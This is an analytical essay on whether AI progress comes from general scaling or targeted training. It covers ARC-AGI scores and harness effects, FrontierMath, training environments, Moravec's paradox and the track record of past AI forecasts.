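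OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. With about 172 times as much inference compute, it scored 87.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits the breakthrough to reasoning during the test, and reports that the newest base models, which answer without this reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

This is the best evidence in the record against the pretraining-only claim. The score hardly changed when developers increased pretraining enormously, but it rose sharply when they added a different kind of training and more inference compute. This evidence does not count against the general-method reading of scaling, because reasoning models also improved at mathematics, programming and much else.

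The foundation's explanation is that base models can only recall and blend patterns from their training data. The theorems on chain of thought suggest another possibility, that a model that answers immediately may have too few layers to work through the puzzle, even if it has learned how. People usually solve a puzzle by trying a rule, finding that it fails on the second example, and trying another. The model would have to do all of this in a fixed number of layers.

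ARC Prize reported at the time that OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles. The foundation publishes these puzzles, which don't include the secret ones, so that people can learn the format. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the score depended on it.

### Version 2 and the problem of similar puzzles

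Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. People averaged about five minutes per puzzle. Language models scored close to zero at first. eWeek listed 0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3 scored about 3% in May. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had passed 90%.

The score increases between releases were large and mostly unexplained. IntuitionLabs, citing OpenAI's figures, reports 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI did not publish enough detail about the changes to show whether the increase came from more computing power, a better method or practice on puzzles.

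Some other gains are easier to trace. The company Poetiq built software that had Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Solutions to these puzzles are unusually easy to check, because a proposed rule has to reproduce the example pairs. Revising against a check is a general method, but Chollet and colleagues noted that the versions they had seen were built for particular kinds of task.

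Very small networks also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer, has 7 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2, where o3 had scored lower a few months earlier. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, scored 20% on version 1 by training on one puzzle at a time. Neither can hold a conversation or write a program, so a good score on these puzzles is not enough to show general problem-solving ability. Their results support the critics' view that design can replace a great deal of scale, although general-purpose models later far outscored them.

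ARC Prize found evidence that at least one released model had been trained on a lot of material similar to its ARC-AGI puzzles. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think's chain of thought on a puzzle referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or included the colour code.

The model could have learned the colour code from web pages about the test, so this doesn't prove that Google deliberately trained it on puzzles. But a developer could easily do so by having a model invent new puzzles and solve them, discarding the solutions that fail a check, and training the model on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the rules likely to be in the secret set. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened "accidentally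 or intentionally", though they could not measure how much it helped.

Labs have reasons to care about their ARC-AGI scores. Four of them reported results on the test when they released models in 2025, and ARC Prize knew of at least eight efforts to solve it in 2024 by organisations with more than $1 million in funding.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few buttons, but isn't given instructions or a goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The secret games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

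The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. Twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every game, with three times as many actions as people, would therefore score about 0.7%. The launch scores of 0.5% and below do not mean that the models could do nothing, and the rise since then looks steeper than a simple count of completed levels would.

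The human comparison also needs care. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The human baseline has also changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original baseline was the second-best of ten players and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. ARC Prize's April paper uses roughly the middle player among those who finished and gives the same model 0.50%. The easier baseline probably explains the difference.

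The next set of models still scored very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with two scores that people have often confused.

### What the two Astra scores mean

A harness is the software that shows the model each position in the game and passes on its chosen action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model write notes to itself and carry them forward. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which instead uses the developer's own memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the conversation when it becomes too long.

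OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. With reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

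Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's memory settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the secret ones. Better memory settings raise both models' scores, but they can't explain why Astra did so much better than its predecessor under either arrangement.

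More inference compute helped, though not consistently, when Astra had to rely on its notes. On the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off. Keeping a record of what it had already worked out seems to have helped the model more than thinking longer about each move.

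The memory features are a general method, since OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a contrasting example of targeted work, in which researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and the foundation then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Astra also partly met the stricter test of tool use, in which a model has a general tool and must decide how to use it. In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize does not treat these runs as comparable with its human tests, because the people tested had no such tools.

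Astra matched people on the test's own measure of efficiency. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the typical tester on 96% of levels. But it cost much more than the human testers. The Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they completed.

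Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, then 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The page doesn't give the harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result.

The cause of the rise is still uncertain. The secret games were new to the models, which rules out simple memorisation, but a developer could have trained a model on thousands of other games with grids, buttons and hidden goals. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official scores, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. OpenAI says only in general terms that Astra's abilities come from pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Success on unfamiliar games is evidence of some generality whatever the training was.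 At present, only the developers can say whether achieving it required work aimed at this kind of difficulty. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Olympiad problems and FrontierMath

Mathematics is the other field in which general-purpose models overtook specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

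OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model and credited advances in general reinforcement learning and inference compute. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, but gave more detail about the preparation. It had trained the model on additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data, supplied a selected collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. "General-purpose" therefore describes what such a model can be used for, and a model with that label may still have been prepared for difficult mathematics.

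Even so, these results are evidence against a strong version of the critics' argument. Google DeepMind no longer needed a separate system for geometry or a formal language for the proofs. The remaining targeted work was choosing data and instructions, and the same basic method had produced gains in other fields. Chollet and colleagues list the Olympiad medals, a perfect result in a programming contest, and the gains on ARC-AGI-2 as achievements of reasoning systems. They argue that such systems succeed where pretraining supplies enough knowledge of the subject and answers can be checked reliably.

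FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, meets both conditions, since each problem has an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, introduced Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025. At that time, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set of 43 problems.

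The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Epoch published the revised set in June 2026 as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error in the expected answer can make a correct solution count as wrong. Fixing such errors would raise any good model's score, but could not plausibly explain most of a rise from two or three solved problems to nearly the whole set.

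It is hard to tell what produced the progress on very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some to check whether this gives OpenAI an unfair advantage. OpenAI has not published how much mathematics Astra practised on, how developers selected it, or how large the model is. Fourteen months of progress shows that current methods can overcome difficulties that looked formidable in 2025, but not which part of those methods was necessary.

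### A better model with less training compute

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 is a rare chance to separate progress from the size of pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time and was trained mainly by the older method of scaling up pretraining. GPT-5 followed in August and was much better at mathematics, programming and puzzles. On version 1 of ARC-AGI, GPT-4.5 scored about 10% and GPT-5 about 66%.

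Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller base model and used more compute for reinforcement learning, which was improving models more per unit of compute at the time. If the estimate is right, neither a larger pretraining run nor more total training compute can explain the improvement.

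Epoch inferred the amounts because OpenAI published neither. The models also differ in their data and in six months of other technical improvements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show that scale had stopped mattering. Epoch expected the next generation to use more training compute again, as developers spent more on the newer kind of training. GPT-5 also used inference compute that GPT-4.5 did not, and a company that counts this as scaling can reasonably say scaling produced the gain.

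### The market for practice tasks

Developers now pay for large numbers of problems to use in reinforcement learning. A training environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic check. The model might have to process a refund in a copy of an online shop, where the check reads the resulting order record, or repair a fault in a software project, where the check runs the project's tests. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes this as training on specific tasks in a reinforcement learning "gym". An industry of data suppliers also pays experts to do difficult work and record how they did it, because such records are rare on the internet.

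Patel, the podcast host, has argued that this spending is hard to reconcile with the expectation that general ability will come soon. A new employee can learn a company's software on the job. If models could do the same, or were about to, developers would have little reason to build a practice version of every browser task and spreadsheet beforehand. On this view, developers pay for environments because models do not acquire the skills without targeted training.

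*ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that gathering knowledge of a field and building reliable checks is expensive, and predicts that automation will reach new fields in the order in which companies find this work worth paying for. If that is right, what models can do will depend on where companies invest.

Defenders of scaling can reply that training in many environments is meant to teach skills that also work outside them. A model that has practised on thousands of different programs may learn to explore an unfamiliar menu, notice a failed step and try something else, much as the CoinRun agents began to solve new levels after training on thousands of others. If so, developers would eventually need fewer new environments for each new skill.

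Spending on training environments also doesn't prove that they are necessary, because a company may buy them to get a skill this year that larger general training would have produced three years later. Nor does needing specialized training show a lack of general intelligence, since people train for years to become surgeons. People and models differ in how much practice they need. A surgeon who changes hospitals doesn't have to repeat thousands of operations to learn the new record system.

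The spending is therefore good evidence that general training has not produced these skills quickly or cheaply enough for the companies that need them, but weaker evidence about what would happen with more scale. A developer could test the reply by leaving one whole field, such as accounting software, out of training and measuring whether performance in that field improves as it adds other training environments. The results on ARC-AGI-3 would be close to such a test if developers disclosed which games their models had practised on.

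### How broad the abilities are

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI has found that a single common factor accounts for much of the difference between models' scores across many benchmarks. If every skill needed its own preparation, we might expect some models to be excellent at mathematics but poor at programming, and others the reverse.

ARC Prize's results show the same thing on a small scale. Ten of the models it lists scored 98.5% on version 1, and all ten scored between 89% and 96% on version 2. But similar scores on familiar tests do not guarantee similar scores on a new one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on version 1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on version 2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on version 3. Different harnesses might explain part of this gap, but OpenAI's memory settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score,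 while Sonnet's version 3 score is about 28 times Inkling's.

A common factor in models' scores across different tasks would appear if scaling produced general ability, but also if the richest developers prepared their models for every kind of task. A school that can afford better teachers in every subject will have pupils with better marks in all of them, even if learning chemistry does nothing for their French. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another, and correlations between finished models can't establish that.

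The remaining unevenness in models' performance is partly due to how they are tested. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI found that the test harness had been discarding the model's reasoning.

Other gaps are harder to dismiss. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, but its score was only seven points higher. The same two models were 55 points apart on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3. Percentages on different tests do not measure the same thing, but a model that could solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems still had trouble with office software. This looks like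 a mild form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks people find easy are hard for machines.

Physical tasks show a larger gap. Transformer points out that language models have read a vast amount about driving but still can't drive. Waymo's driverless cars can, but they run on a separate system that has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's road total.

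That comparison exaggerates the difference. A teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and Waymo's cars drove many of their miles as taxis, after they could drive well enough to carry passengers. It also isn't a fair test of scaling, because nobody has as much data on physical experience as the internet has text. The comparison does show that scaling on text has not yet produced this skill, and that the best driving system came from years of work on driving.

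There is less evidence about open-ended research, because such research is difficult to score. *ARC-AGI-3* said in April 2026 that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. The same paper cites a system by the physicist Steve Hsu that produced a new result in quantum physics in late 2025. In that system, one model proposed steps and another checked them, which works when a mistake can be recognised soon after it occurs. But a poor choice of research question may look reasonable for years, and current training and tests have no quick way to mark it wrong.

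## Forecasts of which tasks would prove hard

The argument about scaling usually concerns whole tasks and fields, such as driving or scientific research, rather than single puzzles or exam questions. People have been forecasting for decades which of these would be hard for machines, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. If most had been accurate, the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which tasks will be hard would be much weaker.

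### Moravec's paradox and its explanation

The best-known rule for making such forecasts is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, so natural selection has made us extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems difficult only because we have not yet mastered it.

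In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024), Ege Erdil found this explanation incomplete. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore added a second condition, that improving at the skill must have greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly.

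Erdil also explained that evolution could have improved only the brain's design and its way of learning, because the genome is too small to contain what a brain knows. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, while the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. On this account, we have excellent methods for learning old and valuable skills such as seeing and moving, and AI researchers struggle to match them. Our methods for learning newer skills such as mathematics are less refined, and a machine can make up for a worse method with much more data.

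Erdil suggested that this order seems backwards to us because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of everyone else. Almost everyone can walk across a room, while one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. He proposed treating a large gap between typical and excellent performers with equal training as a rough signal that a task should be automated earlier. He expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and digital art to be automated before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

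Progress since then fits this forecast fairly well. But Erdil published it in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, when reasoning models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming, so it was a less risky forecast than it would have been ten years earlier.

### The case against the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objected that nobody has ever tested it. A test would measure how hard many tasks are for people and for machines, and the result would depend on which tasks went into it. His examples fall into four groups:

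| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, deciphering lost scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe without writing papers about them, and serious researchers mostly avoid problems on which they expect no progress. The tasks that AI researchers discuss are therefore mainly ones that people do much better than machines, such as soccer, or much worse, such as web search. Within this selection, people and machines appear to have opposite strengths, even if no such pattern exists across all tasks.

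The results on exams and METR's software tasks support Narayanan here, because problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for models. If the paradox applied to every kind of task, those problems would have tended to be easier for models.

Narayanan also pointed out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until 2012 and 2013, when machines became much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas behind this improvement had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Believing that a problem is deeply hard can therefore give false comfort, and Narayanan warned that people may be making this mistake about robots. He thought they were making the opposite mistake about reasoning by assuming that success at chess will carry over to law or science, where machines can't get quick and accurate feedback on millions of attempts.

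His critique refutes the paradox as a general law, but it is weaker against Erdil's narrower claim. Machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline every cat in a photograph until the 2010s, the order Erdil's explanation predicts. Vision also shows that a skill can arrive late and then improve very fast.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use tasks that nobody had picked with AI in mind, such as a random sample from descriptions of the work people do in every occupation. Forecasters would rank the tasks by difficulty and predict when AI would be able to do each one. The organisers would need to set the standard for success beforehand and record how much work developers put into each task, since a machine may fail at a task only because nobody has tried to build one that can do it.

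Nobody has run such a test. The closest thing is a 2016 survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various things, including 32 specific tasks. At least 24 researchers considered each task. The task descriptions in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) are fairly precise. For instance, folding laundry means doing it as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee.

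The survey falls short of the ideal because its list probably favours tasks that the field found interesting. Grace and colleagues developed the questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers. They tried to account for differences in effort by asking when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The question is reasonable, but the forecasts are hard to check when no lab has tried the task.

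### Wrong dates and wrong order

Suppose a forecaster expects robots to fold laundry in five years and AI to write good essays in ten. If these take ten and twenty years, the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress but was right about which task was harder. If AI writes good essays before robots fold laundry, the forecaster misjudged which task was harder. Only this second error directly supports the counterargument to the critics of scaling, because that argument is about relative difficulty. If multiplying every predicted time by the same factor would correct a forecast, the error was only about speed.

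The table shows some of the 2016 forecasts, using the dates by which Grace and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance of success.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at *Angry Birds* | About 2019 | Not achieved by early 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Achieved in 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | About 2022 | Not achieved by early 2023 |
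| Write simple algorithms in Python | About 2024 | Achieved in 2021 |
| Get high marks for a school history essay | About 2026 | Achieved in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | Very likely achieved by 2026 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worth publishing in top journals | About 2060 | Partly achieved by 2026 |

The dates of achievement are Scott Alexander's judgements, from *Through a Glass Darkly*, his essay on these surveys. The last two outcomes are less certain. Models that reach the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest set can very probably match the best Putnam entrants, who are university students. The new-theorems task also requires the machine to choose what to prove, and to do so routinely. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that no AI would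 get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, its author had decided that this forecast had failed, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous.

The researchers expected machines to fold laundry almost 30 years before they could compete in the Putnam, but the order was almost certainly the reverse. Multiplying all the predicted times by the same factor would not correct these forecasts, because shorter times would make the mathematics forecast more accurate but the laundry forecast less accurate.

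### How much the experts knew about the order

These examples could be exceptions. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks on the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9, so they were very accurate about the overall speed of progress.

To see whether they had also picked the right tasks, Levermore calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

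(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly swapped the dates between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest.

But Levermore tried only one random swap, and it was an unfavourable one. The figures in his table give an average score of about 0.27 over all possible swaps. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 expected successes out of 32) would have scored 0.22. Knowing the expected total was therefore almost as useful as having a separate forecast for each task. Levermore's method is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since he rounded most of their probabilities down.

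Comparing the tasks in pairs avoids the rounding. Across all pairs of one task that AI had achieved by February 2023 and one that it had not, the achieved task had the earlier forecast 61% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost all of this small advantage comes from four tasks that the researchers had put at least 20 years away, and without them the figure falls to 52%. Two of those four were the Putnam contest and proving new theorems. Those two forecasts looked successful in 2023, but they now look like the survey's worst errors because AI has since progressed on both tasks decades faster than expected.

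Levermore noted that AI progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by about the end of 2021. Four were feasible by then, including poker and answering factual questions. The four that were not feasible were folding laundry and three video-game tasks.

### The same questions six years later

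Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. The new forecasts were worse, although the researchers had six more years of evidence. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the researchers had forecast. They had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had achieved some of the tasks before the survey began. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey ended, could more or less do five that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They again expected AI to achieve the *Angry Birds* task first. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI achieved the tasks was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

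Alexander suggested that many respondents had no detailed model of progress and turned a feeling of difficulty into a number of years. In his account, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty, whichever year Grace asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved about three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and six years, as expected if they always gave the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the dates are largely ratings of intuitive difficulty, so their poor order is good evidence for the counterargument.

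The wording of the questions also had a large effect. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, which is logically similar, they answered about 2138. Alexander called the school essay forecast exactly right because his figures gave 2023, but the average over both wordings of the question is 2026.

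Some forecasts improved. The expected date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for new theorems from 2066 to 2037. The researchers had noticed that mathematics was becoming easier for machines, but they still underestimated how soon models would write good essays.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts about broad tasks. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests. One was MATH, the set of competition problems, where the record was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The record reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the score they had expected for June 2025.

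The forecasters also underestimated MMLU, expecting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. On a test of image recognition under deliberate interference, they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. They were partly wrong about relative difficulty, because mathematics progressed much faster than they expected and robust vision more slowly. They still ranked the four final scores almost perfectly, reversing only MMLU and the vision test, which were less than a point apart. Someone who knows the current scores can often guess which test will still have the lowest score a year later without knowing which will improve most.

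In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reviewed his own forecasts for the second year and the reasons he had published for them. He had predicted that general improvements to language models would raise MMLU scores, and GPT-4 set the new record without fine-tuning for the test. On MATH, he had expected progress to come from both larger models and methods suited to mathematics. The record rose to 69.6%, close to his estimate, with a version of GPT-4 that researchers had fine-tuned on mathematical text and step-by-step solutions. Forecasting the reasons as well as the scores helps with the dispute about scaling, because it separates progress that came with a better general model from progress that took work on a particular subject.

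In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and a reading test. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology does not explain their underestimates of AI.

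The Olympiad question was about timing, so a low probability does not show that participants misjudged the Olympiad's difficulty relative to other tasks. They may have expected slower progress across all of AI.

FrontierMath allows a comparison between forecasts based on judging the problems and forecasts based on following the scores. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve its problems for at least several years. A month later, o3 solved about a quarter of them, and less than two years later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of an even harder set. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, whose forecasts for the end of 2025 were much more accurate than Tao's.

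| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts ranked the four tests' final scores correctly, except that Cybench finished one point above SWE-bench Verified. The starting scores were already in the forecast order, so predicting it took little insight. It was harder to predict which test would improve most. Measured from the original starting scores, the forecasters expected the largest gain on FrontierMath and the smallest on Cybench, but Cybench gained more than FrontierMath. Many forecasters probably knew o3's results, and their expected gains look much more accurate when measured from those. Four tests are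 too few to settle whether forecasters can predict which tasks will prove hard.

### Tasks that people thought would be easier

The errors go in both directions. In the mid-2010s, several companies promised driverless cars by about 2020. Waymo had already been testing cars on public roads for years by then, and Narayanan writes that the public is only now waking up to driverless cars and trucks. The researchers in the 2016 survey were more careful, giving even odds that AI would outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, which may turn out to be about right. The companies had commercial reasons to promise an early date, so their mistake is weak evidence of how well disinterested experts can judge difficulty.

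Household robots are a better example, because the surveyed researchers expected a machine to fold laundry by about 2022. In 2026, Narayanan was still asking whether we would have robots at home that fold our clothes. *Angry Birds* is the survey's most famous failed forecast, but it is weaker evidence because no major lab had much reason to spend a year on it, so the task may have been feasible all along.

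Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, graded his own forecasts for 2017. He had given 60% chances to speech recognition being essentially solved that year and to a particular kind of progress at the video game *StarCraft*, and he marked both forecasts as false. Speech recognition later improved enough for Levermore to count the survey's transcription task as achieved by 2023. Brundage's speech recognition forecast therefore seems to have been wrong about timing, since the task was easier than many that remained unsolved but harder than he had thought.

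### Why famous surprises mislead

People retell the Olympiad and MATH forecasts because they failed so badly, and few remember forecasts that missed by a few points. A list of well-known cases will therefore make forecasters look worse than they are. A review of past AI forecasts by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) similarly found that people commonly exaggerate the hype implied by the best-known predictions from the 1950s to the early 1970s.

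Larger collections of forecasts give a more moderate picture. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* finds that combined forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, clearly beat simple baselines on 152 resolved questions about AI. Alexander cites another analysis in which Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by less on AI questions than on questions in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. That result also includes questions about climate and weapons, and many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events, which such a formula predicts well.

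These collections mostly show how well people forecast whether something will happen by a certain date. They provide little evidence about whether people can rank tasks by difficulty. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose writers grade their own predictions, describes its misses as "Timing, more than direction". But its examples are about trade policy and spending, and its writers decided what counted as the right direction. For the 2016 list of tasks, the researchers predicted the overall pace better than the order.

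### Extending trends or reasoning from first principles

Forecasters who distrust intuition can extend the trend in what AI already does, or reason from first principles about the data, computing power and learning methods a task requires. Erdil (2025) argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that trends are often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent, while first principles are much better for tasks it can hardly do.

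The forecasts of test scores fit the first half of this. Forecasts for FrontierMath, made after o3 had reached 24%, were nearly right, but those for MATH, made when the record was 6.9%, were far too low. Brundage's forecast for Atari games, which extrapolated from scores that were already rising, was also successful. Extrapolation gives little guidance before scores have begun to rise.

Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation are forecasts about which kinds of task AI could do. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would remain limited to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning soon disproved this. Later writers treated AI as a machine for making predictions, which was what it did best in the 2010s, and did not foresee systems that write and program. Both groups assumed that AI would always work as it did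 at the time. Critics who say that language models will always lack some ability risk making the same mistake. However, Erdil chose these failures to make his point, so they are a biased sample too.

His own method starts from the brain. A person's brain does roughly 10²⁴ calculations by the age of 30. The computing power used to train the leading models passed that amount in about 2023, and models see at least as much data as a person in most fields. In Erdil's view, what they lack is a learning method as good as the brain's. He supposed that finding one could take anywhere from the computing power spent so far, which he put at up to 10³⁰ calculations, to 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. If each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be enough, and cumulative computing power grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

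3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then added that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power. The calculation is clear, but its result depends mostly on the assumption that every tenfold increase is equally likely, for which there is no evidence. The calculation also gives only a date for human-level AI in general. To predict the order in which machines would master tasks, Erdil returned to Moravec's paradox and expected them to do well first where they have the most data and where human learning methods are least refined.

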